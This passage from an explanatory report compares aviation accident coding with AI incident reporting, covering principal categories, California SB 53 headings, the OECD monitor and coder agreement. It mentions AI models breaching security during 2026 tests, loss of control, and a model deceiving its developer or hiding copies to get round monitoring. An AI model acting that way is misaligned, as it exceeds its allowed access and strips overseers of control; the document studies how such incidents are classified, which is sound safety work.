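The developers named one kind of failure, or close to one, in their early labels and several in their later, longer reports. This suggests that they left out the other kinds at first more because a headline is short than because the explanations conflict.

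The outside investigators seem to be an exception, but they had agreed with OpenAI to leave the training causes and the safeguards out of their investigation. Investigators who study only the agents' behaviour are likely to find the problems there. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover the nature of the misbehaviour and its root causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged it.

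Neither set of events can show how often the causes would combine in a catastrophe. Both came from tests in which companies told models to attack something and switched off some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic also found its cases by searching for this kind of incident. Investigators who look long enough will probably find several causes for almost any event, so the number of causes in a report depends partly on how hard they looked. The cases do show that one real event can fit all three labels, at least on the looser definitions.

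### How aviation counts accidents

Aviation safety officials face the same problem and have a settled way of handling it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, shares a list of accident categories with the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a US partnership between government and industry. ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) explains that the categories, which include "loss of control", are meant to support safety data analysis.

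In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, as Stix and colleagues report. An accident can enter this category for many reasons, including an engine failure or an abrupt manoeuvre, and these have their own categories on the same list, so the list is mixed. It also includes "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without losing control of it. Aviation's definition counts a crew as having been in control if it could have steered away but didn't know it needed to. The officials who gave out the wrong vaccine dose were in much the same position, but whether people in that position are in control was left open for AI.

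Coders may put one accident in several categories. For example, IO-Aero's *Aviation Occurrence Categories*, which reproduces the category definitions, places an engine failure followed by loss of control in both categories. ICAO has the same rule for an abrupt manoeuvre that leads to loss of control.

Suppose an engine fails soon after take-off. The crew swerve sharply to avoid a radio mast, lose control and crash, and all 90 people on board die. A coder would record an engine failure, an abrupt manoeuvre and loss of control in flight. Adding up the totals for these three categories would count the crash as three accidents and the 90 deaths as 270.

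CAST therefore has a second rule for totals. FAA's *Fatalities by CICTT Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2023), a chart from the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers 51 fatal accidents to commercial jets between 2009 and 2018. CAST assigned each one to a single *principal* category. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), an annual publication whose latest edition covers 1959 to 2025, has a section on the same set of categories. If loss of control is the principal category for the invented crash, the two rules give these results:

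| Category | Every category that applies | Principal category only |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 1 accident, 90 deaths | – |
| Abrupt manoeuvre | 1 accident, 90 deaths | – |
| Loss of control in flight | 1 accident, 90 deaths | 1 accident, 90 deaths |
| Sum | 3 accidents, 270 deaths | 1 accident, 90 deaths |

The principal category need not be the initiating cause, which here was the engine failure. Counting the accident under engine failure instead would change the subtotals but not the total. So a list can mix causes with the conditions they lead to and still give a correct total, as long as someone assigns each accident to a single category before adding up the counts.

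### Reporting laws and incident databases for AI

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Stix and colleagues point out that these include loss of control. The law's definition covers any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
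- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

One event can easily fall under several of these headings. The grid disaster would fall under the second and third, and perhaps the fourth if the system hid its copies from its developers. This overlap does not affect the duty to report, because falling under any one heading is enough. It could cause double counting in the summaries of the reports that California must by law publish every year from 2027, but officials can avoid this by counting incidents before they count headings.

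The third heading also combines a state, loss of control, with an outcome, injury to people. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the 2026 breaches, so they would not count as loss of control under this law, even if every investigator had used the term.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that records harms separately from causes. Its entry on the Anthropic breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has fields for the industry, who was affected and the types of harm, which are listed as economic or property harm and reputational harm. The cause appears only in a written explanation, which describes a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments. Someone using this entry is unlikely to add causes and harms together by mistake, but counting the incidents that involved a misconfiguration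 would take extra work because the cause is in free text.

A database also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. A single OECD entry covers all the breaches that Anthropic had disclosed by then. Anthropic counted three incidents because it treated four runs against the same company as one. Counting each run separately would give six. Any of these units is acceptable, but someone who merged two databases with different units could count the same break-in twice, even if the categories didn't overlap.

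AI software wrote the explanation in the OECD entry, and there don't seem to be any published figures on how often a second coder would agree with the monitor's labels. The AI Risk Repository has the same gap. Such figures would need careful reading. If two coders each name error as the main cause of 80 incidents out of 100, they will agree on about 68 by chance (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

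kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Coders who agreed on 84 of the incidents would score (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Coders would probably agree more often on whether a factor was present than on which factor was the main one. Two people reading the reports on Anthropic's models could both record a misconfiguration and reckless behaviour, yet disagree about which should be the main category.

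### What a single category leaves out

Critics can object that a single principal category hides the other factors that contributed to an accident. Suppose CAST had put 15 of the 51 jet accidents under loss of control and two under engine failure, but six of the 15 had begun when an engine failed. Engines would then have played a part in eight accidents, four times the number listed under engine failure. An airline would need to know about all eight when deciding how much to spend on maintenance.

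Trends can mislead in the same way. If better engines had prevented those six accidents, the loss-of-control figure would have fallen from 15 to 9, and pilot trainers might have taken the credit. This matters because, according to the FAA chart, CAST uses principal categories partly to judge whether safety measures are working.

The objection is a good reason to record other categories alongside the principal one, but the principal category is still needed because the full list can't give a total by itself. Recording both takes little extra work and lets analysts use the principal category to count accidents and the full list to decide what to prevent.

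Keeping the full list matters more in AI records, because early judgements about the main cause may not last. The OECD entry dates from 1 September, about a week before Anthropic withdrew its view that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Editors of a database that stored only a principal cause would have had to choose between misconfiguration and misalignment, and either choice would have left out something that Anthropic still considers true. If the database had listed every contributing cause, they could have added another when Anthropic changed its view.

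An outside body with access to the evidence would be a better choice than the developer for assigning the principal label. Developers know most about their own incidents, but they might prefer a label that sounds easy to fix, and "operational failure" sounds easier to fix than "misalignment". Nothing in these reports shows that this preference influenced either company, and Anthropic revised its label in the less flattering direction.
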